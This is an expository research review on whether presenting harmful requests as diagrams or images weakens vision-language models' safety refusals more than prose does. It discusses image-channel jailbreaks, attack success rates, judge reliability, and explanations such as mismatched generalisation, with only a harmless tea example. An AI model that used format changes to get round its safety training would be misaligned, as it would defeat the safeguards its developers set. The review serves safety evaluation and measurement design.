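# Whether diagrams weaken AI safety training more than prose does

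## The question and the terms it needs

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most current chat assistants are VLMs, so a user can attach a photograph, a scanned page or a chart and ask about it. After the main training run, developers give these models safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. This training seems to work less well when a request comes with a picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLMs can comply with harmful requests in images that their underlying language models would refuse as text. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 972 requests to several models, both as text alone and as text with an image. With the image, refusals fell by about 32 per cent on average across four open models, by 26 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and by 22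 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash.

A narrower claim is that a model refuses a harmful request in prose but answers when the same content arrives as a diagram, because the diagram makes the procedure easier to reconstruct. A diagram here means a representation in which position and connecting lines carry meaning, such as a flowchart, chart or schematic. Studies of flowcharts provide direct evidence on whether models behave this way, but the proposed explanation is harder to establish. Turning prose into a drawing changes the request in several ways at once, any of which could lower refusals. Refusals also fell in the *MMAligner* comparison, where the images were not flowcharts.

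### How an image reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has to arrive in the same form. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the LLaVA model, describes a simple way to do this. A vision encoder (a network already trained on images) turns the image X into a grid of features Z. A trained matrix W then maps each feature to a vector of the same length as a word's vector:

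H = W · Z

The vectors in H are visual tokens, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the text.

Later models refine this design. In Qwen3-VL, a small network called a merger compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token (Qwen, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes encoders that cut the image into patches 16 pixels wide and pass on a limited number of tokens, with the limit set between 70 and 1,120. A crowded flowchart may well lose its small labels at the low end of that range.

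Some recent models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels and projects them into the language model's vector space with one matrix multiplication. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes a similar design in Inkling-Small, a Thinking Machines Lab model that uses patches of 40 by 40 pixels and a four-layer network.

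In all these designs, an arrow in a flowchart reaches the language model as a pattern spread over visual tokens, and the model has to infer that the arrow links two boxes. A word inside a box also arrives as pixels rather than as the text token it would be if typed.

### Safety training and its measurement

For years developers treated refusal as a yes-or-no decision about the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This method is brittle because rewording a request can change whether the model refuses. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. Both questions were typed prose, so a comparison of prose with diagrams has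 to keep the wording fixed.

Their replacement, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

A clearly unsafe answer receives no reward, however helpful it is, but a safe, general answer to a borderline question can receive a substantial one. A model trained this way may therefore refuse less often without giving more harmful help.

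The refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a substantively helpful answer, as scored by a judge. The judge is a model or person who labels each answer as a refusal, a harmless reply or a harmful one. One reason to report the two rates separately is that they need not add up to 100 per cent, since a model that misreads a diagram and explains something else has neither refused nor helped. In the *MMAligner* tests, 1 to 16 per cent of the answers that were not refusals were off topic, depending on the model.

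Judges also differ in what they count as success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a judge that checks whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each on a five-point scale. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes another, JADES, which splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

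The choice of judge matters a great deal. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97 per cent of the harmful answers, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6 and 65 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges often do little better than chance when the attack, the model or the topic differs from what developers validated them on. Its human labellers saw only answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the result describes contested cases rather than plain refusals, which are easier to score.

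A noisy judge does limited damage if it errs equally on both sides of a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what happens when it does not. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected attack success rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

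In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. Because its errors fall differently on the two systems, the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. They apply the same reasoning to two ways of putting a request to one system. If answers to diagrams are vaguer or more garbled than answers to prose, a judge's errors could produce a measured gap where no real one exists.

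The number of attempts must also be the same for diagrams and prose. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A study that samples many answers per diagram but only one per prose request therefore compares different quantities.

The refusal threshold is how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses it. This is separate from the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A format that raises the threshold should reduce refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that seem alarming, while a format that weakens the model's ability to tell them apart may not reduce refusals of the harmless ones. Tests that use only harmful requests therefore cannot distinguish the two effects.

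### Two accounts of why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two general reasons why a safety-trained model still answers some harmful requests. Both are about text, but most later work on images relies on one or the other.

Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. A request can make these aims conflict, so that the model has to disobey a harmless-looking instruction in order to refuse. To test this, Wei and colleagues removed the conflict from an attack but kept the rest of its form. On 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 25 per cent to zero in one test and from 22 to 6 per cent in another.

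The other is mismatched generalisation. A model's main training covers far more kinds of input than its safety training does, so the model can work with some formats in which it hasn't learned to refuse. The best evidence comes from comparing an older model with a newer one. When Wei and colleagues encoded the 32 prompts in a way that hid the ordinary wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to follow them, with 91 per cent of its answers unclear and 3 per cent harmful. GPT-4's greater skill let it read the encoding, and 34 per cent of its answers were harmful. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix this unless safety training became equally broad.

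Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested, and say their confirmation is indirect. But mismatched generalisation fits what developers now publish about images. Qwen lists about 30 million in-house samples for reading text in pictures and 3 million PDFs for learning document layout, so its models get ample practice at reading. It is not yet clear whether refusal training also extends to diagrams.

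### Five explanations

At least five things could make a model refuse less often when a request is given as a drawing. They can all apply at once, to different degrees in different models.

- Easier reconstruction. The diagram makes the order and dependence of the steps explicit, so the model spends less effort searching for them and assembles a usable answer more readily. This is the original claim, and it borrows from Larkin and Simon's theory of why diagrams help people.
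- An unfamiliar format. Safety training contained few harmful requests in this form. Here the structure does no work of its own, and any format that the model can read but safety training skipped should have a similar effect, including a typed one.
- The image channel. The same words have a different effect when they arrive as pixels.
- The mere presence of an image. An attached picture shifts the decision even if it carries no part of the request, the possibility that *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) isolates.
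- Added content or framing. The drawing comes with extra details, or with a typed instruction that the prose version lacked; *MMJailBench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks left such factors entangled.

Work on harmless tasks makes it plausible that the image format itself weakens safety training. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images of that text. Most of the models wrote answers to the images that were 8.6 to 85 times shorter and skipped the step-by-step working. If less reasoning also means less checking against a safety policy, putting a request in an image could by itself lower refusals, though Sun and colleagues measured only accuracy. The effect on accuracy varies. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that showing text as an image lowered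 accuracy by 31 points in one model and 0.3 in another.

Adding an image to a harmful request can make a model refuse more or less often. When Li and colleagues attached a blank picture to harmful requests typed as text, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 90.7 to 85.2 per cent, while that of Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 85.6 to 95.6 per cent.

### One task in four versions

Making tea is enough to show how researchers can pull some of these explanations apart. In prose, the task might read:

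> Boil the water, and put a tea bag in a cup before or after it boils. Pour the water into the cup and wait four minutes. Take the bag out. If you want milk, add it. Then drink the tea.

Structured text is typed text whose layout or markup shows relations explicitly, such as a table or a list of links. The same task as a list of links:

- boil water → pour
- put bag in cup → pour
- pour → wait four minutes
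- wait four minutes → take bag out
- take bag out → milk wanted?
- milk wanted? (yes) → add milk
- milk wanted? (no) → drink
- add milk → drink

The third version is rendered prose, a picture of the paragraph with its wording unchanged. The fourth is a drawn flowchart, which puts the steps in boxes and replaces the typed links with arrows.

Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other. If the tea paragraph had said only "Boil the water. Put a tea bag in a cup", a reader could not tell whether the order mattered. The flowchart would have had to show whether it did, so the two would not be equivalent. *IsoBench* (2024) is a set of harmless problems that each come as one image and several kinds of text. Its network problems have a similar difficulty, because the drawing marks the start and end points by colour, which a typed table of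 numbers cannot do. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which reuses those problems, names the two points in the typed question to keep the versions equivalent.

Informationally equivalent representations are also computationally equivalent if the same inferences are equally easy in both. The two tea versions probably aren't computationally equivalent, because a reader who wants to know what must happen before pouring can look for the lines ending in "pour" in the list, but has to read through the sentences in the paragraph. According to the reconstruction claim, a difference of this kind also lowers refusals.

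The four versions form a grid:

| | Relations left to the wording | Relations explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | prose | structured text |
| Shown as an image | rendered prose | drawn flowchart |

Comparing across a row isolates the effect of structure. If easier reconstruction is what matters, refusals should fall from prose to structured text even without an image. Comparing down the left-hand column isolates the effect of the image channel, because the same wording appears first as text and then as an image. The right-hand column isolates it less well, since a drawing also has a layout that a typed list lacks. The drawing and the typed version can still have the same content. *Flowchart2Mermaid* (2025) describes a tool that keeps a flowchart and its typed code in sync through every edit.

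Prose against drawn flowchart is the diagonal, and it changes structure and channel together. With R for the refusal rate, the total drop splits into two parts:

R(prose) − R(flowchart) = [R(prose) − R(rendered prose)] + [R(rendered prose) − R(flowchart)]

The first bracket is the effect of the channel, and the second is the effect of structure within images. The same total can also be split using structured text as the intermediate step. If the two splits attribute different amounts to channel and structure, the two interact, and no single number describes the effect of either.

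A comparison can mislead if it doesn't separate structured text, such as code, from prose. *IsoBench* supplies functions as both ordinary mathematical notation and program code. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* used the notation as its text version, because with code, an advantage of code over prose would have looked like an advantage of text over images. Diagrams written as code raise the same problem here.

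The grid does not cover all five explanations. Testing whether the presence of an image matters requires a fifth condition, the typed prose with a blank picture attached. Ruling out framing requires giving every version the same accompanying instruction. Unfamiliarity is the hardest explanation to separate from structure, because a list of links is more explicit than a paragraph and very likely rarer in safety training. If a model refused the list less often than the paragraph, either difference could be the cause.

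## What diagrams do for human reasoners

The idea that a diagram makes a procedure easier to reconstruct comes from research on human reasoning. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) tried to explain why people so often start physics and geometry problems by drawing. They built formal models of a problem solver and ran no experiments on people, so their numerical results are counts of operations in a model.

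Larkin and Simon compared two ways of laying out information on paper. A sentential representation lists its elements in a single sequence, like the sentences of a text. A diagrammatic representation indexes them by position on a plane, so a reader who looks at one spot finds everything recorded there. Larkin and Simon translated the same verbal problem into formal sentences and then into a diagram, making the two informationally equivalent. They then asked how much work a solver has to do with each one without converting it into the other.

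The answer depends on more than the marks on the page. A representation, in their sense, also includes the rules that the reader applies to those marks, and its efficiency depends on how the reader's attention moves. Each rule has conditions and an action: if certain facts are present, add a new one. Applying a rule involves three processes:

- Search: finding the facts that the rule needs.
- Recognition: noticing that those facts match the rule's conditions.
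- Inference: adding the new fact.

Search takes longer in a list of sentences than in a diagram because related facts may be far apart in the list. Recognition also varies with format. Most people can see a peak in a plotted curve, for example, but not in a table of the same coordinates. Larkin and Simon found much less difference in inference. Once readers have found and recognised the same facts, they draw the conclusion by the same step in either format.

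### The pulley problem

Their simplest example is a problem in mechanics. A weight hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the rope's right end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C helps hold up the second weight. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, and the system is in balance. How heavy is the second weight compared with the first?

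Larkin and Simon turned this text into 25 formal elements, such as "the first weight hangs from rope p", and wrote four physics rules to apply to them. Their model reader searches the list one element at a time, resumes near the last useful fact, and checks new conclusions first. If a rule requires something to be absent, the reader has to check the whole list.

In the table, p and q are the two sides of the rope over pulley A. Segment x holds up pulley A and runs over pulley B to become y, which runs under pulley C to become z. Segment s joins pulley C to the second weight. The first weight has a value of 1.

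| Step | Conclusion | Elements searched in the sentences | Lookup in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p alone holds the first weight, so its tension is 1 | 25 | From the weight to p |
| 2 | q is the other side of the same rope, so its tension is 1 | 7 | Across pulley A to q; the reader may try x first |
| 3 | x holds up pulley A, so its tension is 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 | From pulley A to x; the reader may try the second weight first |
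| 4 | y continues x over pulley B, so its tension is 2 | 19 | Across pulley B to y |
| 5 | z continues y under pulley C, so its tension is 2 | 14 | Across pulley C to z; the reader may try s first |
| 6 | s hangs from pulley C, so its tension is 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 | From pulley C to s |
| 7 | q and s hold the second weight, so it weighs 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 | From s to the weight |

Both readers make the same seven inferences, but the reader of the sentences checks 138 elements to make them. Steps 1 and 7 account for 56 of these checks, because each requires confirming that no other rope is attached to the weight. Someone looking at the diagram sees every attached rope at once. They never have more than two neighbouring places to look next, and they find out immediately if they choose the wrong one. Larkin and Simon give no matching total for the diagram, so the reduction in searching can't be given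 as an exact ratio.

The drawing also removes the need to keep track of labels. It shows the second weight as one object in one place, while a reader of the sentences has only the weight's name to connect the statement that it hangs from q with the statement that it hangs from s. Brown University's *Multimedia I*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, lists the lookups that the original wording requires. After tracing pulley C to the ceiling, the reader has to go back and check what pulley A was attached to.

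Larkin and Simon consider the effect on recognition more important, and they illustrate it with a geometry proof. The problem is to prove that two triangles match, but the text does not list their sides or angles. Larkin and Simon's program began with 15 elements and had to add 78 more, such as points, segments and angles, before it could use the theorems. Applying the theorems then added only ten. Larkin and Simon assume that a person looking at the drawing gets the 78 with almost no effort, because the visual system supplies them. This part of the diagram's advantage therefore also depends on human vision.

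Larkin and Simon argue that diagrams of abstract relations, such as supply and demand curves, bring benefits similar to those of diagrams of physical arrangements. A flowchart is a diagram of the abstract kind. They also grant that sentences can preserve an order in time. A prose recipe already gives its steps in sequence, so by their theory a flowchart should help little with a simple chain of steps. It should help more if the procedure branches, or if one step depends on several others that the text mentions far apart.

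### Limits and later criticism

A diagram helps only readers who have rules for using it, which is why the "sometimes" in Larkin and Simon's title matters. Physics students who lack these rules will find diagrams largely useless. Even recognizing words can depend on the script. Someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters has great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters, although they know the language and both alphabets. Training can presumably fix this, but the reader has to learn new rules for the new format.

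A diagram can also have a bad layout. It lets people put related facts together, but they don't always do so. In a free-body diagram, for instance, each object gets its own sketch showing all the forces that act on it. Beginners often put a force in the wrong sketch, which separates facts that belong in the same equation.

Scaife and Rogers (1996), in *External cognition*, reviewed research on diagrams, animation and virtual reality. They found many studies of whether graphics help but very little explanation of how. They praised Larkin and Simon (1987) for proposing an explicit model, but objected that it leaves open how much the diagram contributes to the reasoning and how much happens in the reader's head. They also repeated Koedinger and Anderson's suggestion that reading a fact off a picture may seem easy only because people have had so much practice at it.

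Scaife and Rogers proposed three terms for what an external representation can do. Computational offloading means that it reduces the mental effort a problem takes. Re-representation means that a different form with the same underlying structure makes a problem easier or harder, as Arabic numerals make multiplication easier than Roman ones do. Graphical constraining means that a drawing limits what a reader can infer from it. A flowchart may have to put steps in an order that the prose leaves open, as in the tea example, which makes the two versions no longer equivalent.

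Scaife and Rogers review a set of experiments that shows how much the choice of diagram matters. Bauer and Johnson-Laird gave people logic problems that required them to keep several possibilities in mind. Their first diagrams, which used arbitrary symbols, helped little. They then redrew the problems as electrical circuits with switches, and as jigsaws with missing pieces, and people solved these faster and more accurately than the verbal versions. Scaife and Rogers suspect that the new drawings and instructions together turned the logic problem into a different, simpler task. If so, the experiments do not isolate the effect of drawing the problem.

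They also warn against what they call the resemblance fallacy, the assumption that a picture produces a mental representation with the same form. Cheng, Lowe and Scaife (1999), in *Cognitive Science Approaches To Understanding Diagrammatic Representations*, describe how beginners in meteorology treated two distant clusters of lines on a weather map as separate, while professionals grouped them together. The marks on the page therefore did not determine what a reader saw. Cheng and his co-authors add that diagrams are too varied for results about one type to apply to the rest.

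### Experiments with instructions

Few experiments compare a procedure in prose with the same procedure as a diagram. More often, one group gets a text and another gets the text plus a picture. The second group usually learns more, but it has also received more information. Menendez (2026) says in *Learning With Diagrams and Visualizations*, a review of research on science and mathematics teaching, that few studies separate the effect of the format from the effect of the extra information. Matching the content is difficult because a picture shows many relations of size and position that would take a long time to describe.

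Passera (2018), in *Flowcharts, Swimlanes, and Timelines*, came close to a controlled comparison of prose and diagrams. She took the 20-page standard contract terms that Finnish public bodies use when they buy services and turned them into 23 diagrams that kept the original sentences and terminology. Legal experts confirmed that the information was the same. The 72 participants, who all worked on public procurement, each answered five questions with the prose and five with the diagrams, in a randomised order. They were faster (t = −6.206) and more accurate (t = 4.238) with the diagrams, both with p < 0.001.

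A t statistic depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the sample. Dividing each one by the square root of the sample size, 72, gives a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in speed and 0.5 in accuracy, where the standard deviation is how much the difference varied from person to person. Both effects are substantial, particularly as some participants said they knew the old document almost by heart.

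It is less clear what produced these results. The diagrams put related clauses on one page, while in the prose they were often pages apart. This reduces searching in the way Larkin and Simon describe, but better-organised prose might have achieved some of the same reduction. Passera also broke the sentences into shorter pieces and added icons.

In *Selecting and switching*, Boekelder and Steehouder (1998) asked people to choose one of eight buttons on a control panel, based on the panel's settings. The instructions came as a flowchart, one of two kinds of tree diagram, a decision table or a list. People made more errors with the table, and they took longer with the table and the list than with the three diagrams, which did not differ from one another. The table and the list are structured text, so in this experiment drawn branches helped people more than typed structure did. Boekelder and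 Steehouder suggest that people found their place more easily in a diagram, including after looking away at the panel.

Novick and Morse (2000), in *Folding a fish, making a mushroom*, had 180 students fold origami from text alone, text with a picture of the finished object, or text with that picture and a diagram of every step. The picture of the finished object worked as well as the full set of diagrams for objects that took few folds, but no better than text alone for objects that took many. In their last experiment, Novick and Morse varied the number of steps separately from how easily people could work out the steps from the final picture, and found that ease of working them out was the main cause of the difference in how well the picture worked. This supports the idea that diagrams help by making steps easier to recover, though the students with pictures also had more information.

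Research on computer programs gives less support to diagrams. *Flowcharts versus program design languages* (1983) compared flowcharts with a kind of structured text that programmers use to plan code, and found no consistent difference in how well people understood equivalent, readable designs in the two forms. Designers who wrote in the structured text also produced better and more detailed plans than those who drew flowcharts. In *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* (1982), Shneiderman tested people's understanding of a 223-line program. A description of the program's data helped more than a description of the order of its operations, whether in text or graphics, and the content of the description mattered more than its format.

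Diagrams can make instructions easier for people to use, especially when the reader would otherwise have to search through scattered conditions. Well-organised text sometimes works just as well.

### From easier inference to weaker refusal

None of these experiments measured people's willingness to do a task. Passera's participants found the right clause more quickly, and the origami students folded more accurately, but neither group had a reason to decline. Larkin and Simon's theory likewise concerns how much work it takes to reach a conclusion. Applying this work to AI safety training requires assuming that a model is more likely to comply with a request whose content is easier to reconstruct, and the theory gives no reason to assume this.

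The gap is easy to miss because the attack success rate combines willingness with ability. Let R be the refusal rate and u the share of the remaining answers that are substantively helpful. If no refusal counts as a success, then

attack success rate = (1 − R) · u

Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of requests and half of its other answers are helpful. Its attack success rate is 10 per cent. If a clearer format raises the helpful share to three quarters, the rate rises to 15 per cent, even though the model refuses just as often. Larkin and Simon's theory could explain a rise in the helpful share, but diagrams weaken refusal only if they lower the refusal rate.

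Easier reconstruction could even increase refusals. If a request looks harmful only when the reader combines several steps, a format that brings those steps together should help the model detect the harm as well as write the answer. Which effect is larger would depend on how that model's safety training works, which the theory does not cover.

Larkin and Simon's remarks on scripts suggest another way a diagram could lower refusals. They hold that people may fail to retrieve relevant knowledge when a situation appears in a format that doesn't match their rules. A model that learned to refuse mainly from prose might similarly fail to apply what it learned to a harmful request in another format. This is an analogy, since a neural network doesn't store rules of the kind they describe. It also supports mismatched generalisation rather than easier reconstruction, because the diagram would lower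 refusals by being unfamiliar, not by being clearer.

### Whether a transformer has to search

The premise that a diagram is easier for a model to reconstruct is also open to doubt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which do not read a list one item at a time. The argument that follows rests on how transformers work, not on an experiment comparing how much searching they do with diagrams and with prose.

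When a transformer processes a token, it compares that token with itself and every earlier one. In the basic form of this operation, called attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here q and k are vectors that the model computes from each token, d is their length, and the sum runs over all the tokens up to i. A large product means token j holds something relevant to token i. The model makes these comparisons in parallel. The formula does not include the distance between tokens, although models also encode each token's position.

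Larkin and Simon's count of 138 depends on a reader who checks one element at a time. They note that a list requires this kind of search unless someone adds an index. A transformer's attention works somewhat like an index, because a later mention of rope q can draw directly on an earlier one. The model does the same number of comparisons whether the two mentions are next to each other or a page apart. It also doesn't have to find its place again after looking from the text to a control panel. Much of the effort that a diagram saves a person may therefore matter little for a model.

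Some difficulties would remain. Attention can give weight to the wrong tokens, especially in a long text with many similar items. The model also has to work out what phrases such as "the right end of this rope" refer to. Explicit labels would help with that, but a typed list can provide them as well as a drawing can. The inferences still have to be made too, and the pulley problem takes seven steps in either format.

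A drawing may also be harder for a model to read than for a person. Larkin and Simon treat the perception of lines and angles as nearly effortless because human vision is so good at it. A vision-language model has to recover boxes, labels and arrows from visual tokens. Benchmarks can measure how reliably it does so.

If this argument is right, explicit structure should help a transformer most as typed text, because the model gets the relations without having to read a picture. In the tea example, the list of links should be easier to use than the drawn flowchart. If making relations easier to reconstruct also lowered refusals, structured text should lower them at least as much as a drawing with the same content. A larger drop for the drawing would suggest that something other than easier reconstruction was responsible.

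Even if refusals dropped for structured text, unfamiliarity could still be the cause. A more direct test would keep the format fixed and vary only how hard the steps are to recover, much as Novick and Morse did with their origami pictures. It would also measure refusals separately from the quality of the answers.

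## How well AI models read diagrams

Researchers have used harmless flowcharts, food webs and circuits to test how well vision-language models read diagrams. Models generally read the words in a diagram well and the connections between them less well. They also tend to answer questions better when given the same content as typed text.

### From flowchart to text

*FlowVQA* (Singh, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn how-to articles, DIY guides and computer code into 2,272 flowcharts, and paired these with 22,413 questions. The best model, GPT-4V, answered 68 per cent correctly. It scored 89 per cent on questions about facts stated in the boxes but only 47 per cent on questions about the chart's shape, such as the number of links. *FlowLearn* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) filled simulated flowcharts with random words, so that a model couldn't guess the connections from the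 words' meaning. The best scores were 83 per cent for reading a marked label and 58 per cent for counting the boxes.

Those models are long out of date, but a later experiment on the same flowcharts is still useful because it compares formats. *Beyond End-to-End VLMs* (Ye, Dash and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called TextFlow, in which a model first converts the flowchart into code that lists its boxes and links. A model then answers the question from the code, without the picture. On 2,005 questions from Singh and colleagues, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.7 to 80.1 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 76.6 to 82.7 per cent. The same model did both steps, so the code contained only what the model had extracted from the image itself. The method depends on a good transcription, though. Qwen2-VL-7B recovered few of the links correctly, and its accuracy fell from 53.4 to 48.4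 per cent.

On a smaller sample, Ye and colleagues also gave the models error-free code in place of the models' own transcriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.0 per cent from the images and 92.6 per cent from the code. The images correspond to the drawn flowchart in the tea example, and the code to the list of links.

The true difference may be smaller. GPT-4 was given the code when it wrote many of the questions, which could favour code as the input. The images also averaged over 5,300 pixels in height, so models may have been unable to read some of the small text even at the highest resolution they support.

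Ye and colleagues examined 50 of Claude's wrong answers and traced most of them to the transcription step. Many of the mistakes were at decision boxes, where several links enter or leave.

### Labels and links

Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, tested separately how well models read labels and links. They drew simple diagrams with two to nine items and random arrows between them, and asked nine models four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o identified which word appeared in the diagram 99.2 per cent of the time, but which pair of words was connected only 76.6 per cent of the time. The averages for all nine models were 87.5 and 58.9 per cent.

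The larger models recognised connections better in real scientific diagrams than in simple ones, even though the real diagrams were more complicated. Hou and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on what they already knew about the subject. When they redrew the simple diagrams so that the arrows joined words with related meanings, average accuracy on connections rose from 58.9 to 70.9 per cent. GPT-4o also gave the same answers about a food web when they removed its arrows or replaced them with random ones. This test used a single diagram, but it fits the other results.

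Studies of harmful diagrams face the same problem. If a model answers a flowchart with a correct procedure, it may have followed the arrows, or it may have read the labels and supplied the order from memory. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. Comparing it with the model's answer to the same chart with the arrows shuffled would help.

### Recovering every link

A model can answer many questions about a diagram without reading all of it. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, set a stricter task, in which the model has to list every box and every link. Their benchmark, Knossos, has 19,200 computer-generated diagrams of six kinds, 1,200 of which they kept for testing. They score the links with a measure called F1. Let P be the share of the links a model lists that are correct, and R the share of the real links that it finds. Then

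F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Finding the boxes is close to solved, with scores of 97.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 96.8 for GPT-5.6. The scores for links are lower and vary a great deal:

| Model | All six kinds | Workflows | Food webs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.2 | 46.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.1 | 59.9 | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 85.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Ariadne | 91.6 | 95.5 | 87.2 |

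The average Knossos diagram has about 13 boxes and 23 links. If a model misses links as often as it invents them, a score of 81 means it misses about four and invents about four. In a workflow, one wrong link can change the order of the steps.

Errors are concentrated in complicated diagrams. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4 on simple diagrams and 76.8 on difficult ones, which generally have more links and crossing lines. The direction of the arrows made little difference to its scores. The hard part seems to be following a line to the correct box when other lines cross it.

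Ariadne, the method in the last row, trains a model on 18,000 Knossos diagrams to list the boxes first and then find the links from a few boxes at a time. Much of the gain comes from the training, since the same model reached 80.0 when Guo and colleagues trained it to do both in one step. This suggests that poor link reading is at least partly due to a lack of practice. The skill transferred only partly to real diagrams from another benchmark, where the trained Qwen model scored 68.6 on one type and 53.2 on the other. GPT-5.6 scored 80.3 and 68.7 on the same types without special training.

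### The same words, typed and shown

Pictures of ordinary text contain no arrows, so they test how well a model reads text in an image without also testing how well it follows links. *VISTA-Bench* compares 1,500 questions presented as typed text and as images of text. GPT-5.2 scored 69.5 per cent on the typed questions and 57.8 per cent on the images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.9 and 80.3 per cent.

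A model could score lower on questions shown as images because it misreads the words or because it reasons less well about words it has read correctly. To investigate, *VISTA-Bench* used separate text-recognition software to convert the rendered questions back into typed text. With the best of three programs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.0 per cent, about halfway between its 52.3 per cent on the images and its 59.1 per cent on the original text. *VISTA-Bench* interprets the remaining 3.1-point gap as evidence that models process typed and pictured language differently. But the converted and original questions were both typed, so transcription mistakes or lost formatting are a simpler explanation. The improvement over the images could also have either cause, because typed text would fix both misreading and weaker reasoning.

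Sun and colleagues separated the two by making each model transcribe the images itself. In the two-pass condition, the model first only copies out the text, then receives that copy as a new typed question. If it had misread the image, the errors would carry over into the copy and accuracy would stay low. In the one-pass condition, the model copies out the text and solves the problem in a single answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a set of school maths problems.

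| Model | Typed | Image | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 68.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B got most of the problems wrong from the images but nearly all of them right from its own transcriptions of them. It must have read the words in the images accurately but failed to work through the problems, which is consistent with the very short answers that most models gave to images. Across all models and tasks, transcription errors correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = 0.163).

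The transcription step in the two-pass test can cause errors of its own. GPT-5.2 did as well with images as with typed text, but lost 28 points when it had to transcribe the images first.

The weakness is also easy to correct with training. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's correct worked answers to problems given as text, paired them with images of the same problems, and trained the model on the pairs. Its accuracy on images rose from 30.7 to 92.7 per cent, even though they left the vision encoder unchanged.

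### Visual errors in current models

More reasoning helps much less when a model has misjudged where something is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short tasks that people find easy. An AI judge attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and a second judge from a different company arrived at nearly the same share. The first judge attributed 31 per cent of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, the largest group, and another 23 per cent to miscounting objects. Because 58 per cent of the tasks included an image, the 73 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much harder the images were.

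Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. They counted a group of four similar tasks as solved only if a model got all four right on four tries each. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

This seems to conflict with the results for rendered maths problems, where the missing reasoning was the main cause of failure, but the images differ. Models can usually read the words in a picture of a paragraph, so their remaining difficulty is in using them. In a drawn flowchart, the model also has to see which boxes the lines join. If it misreads a link at the start, reasoning for longer may only build on the mistake.

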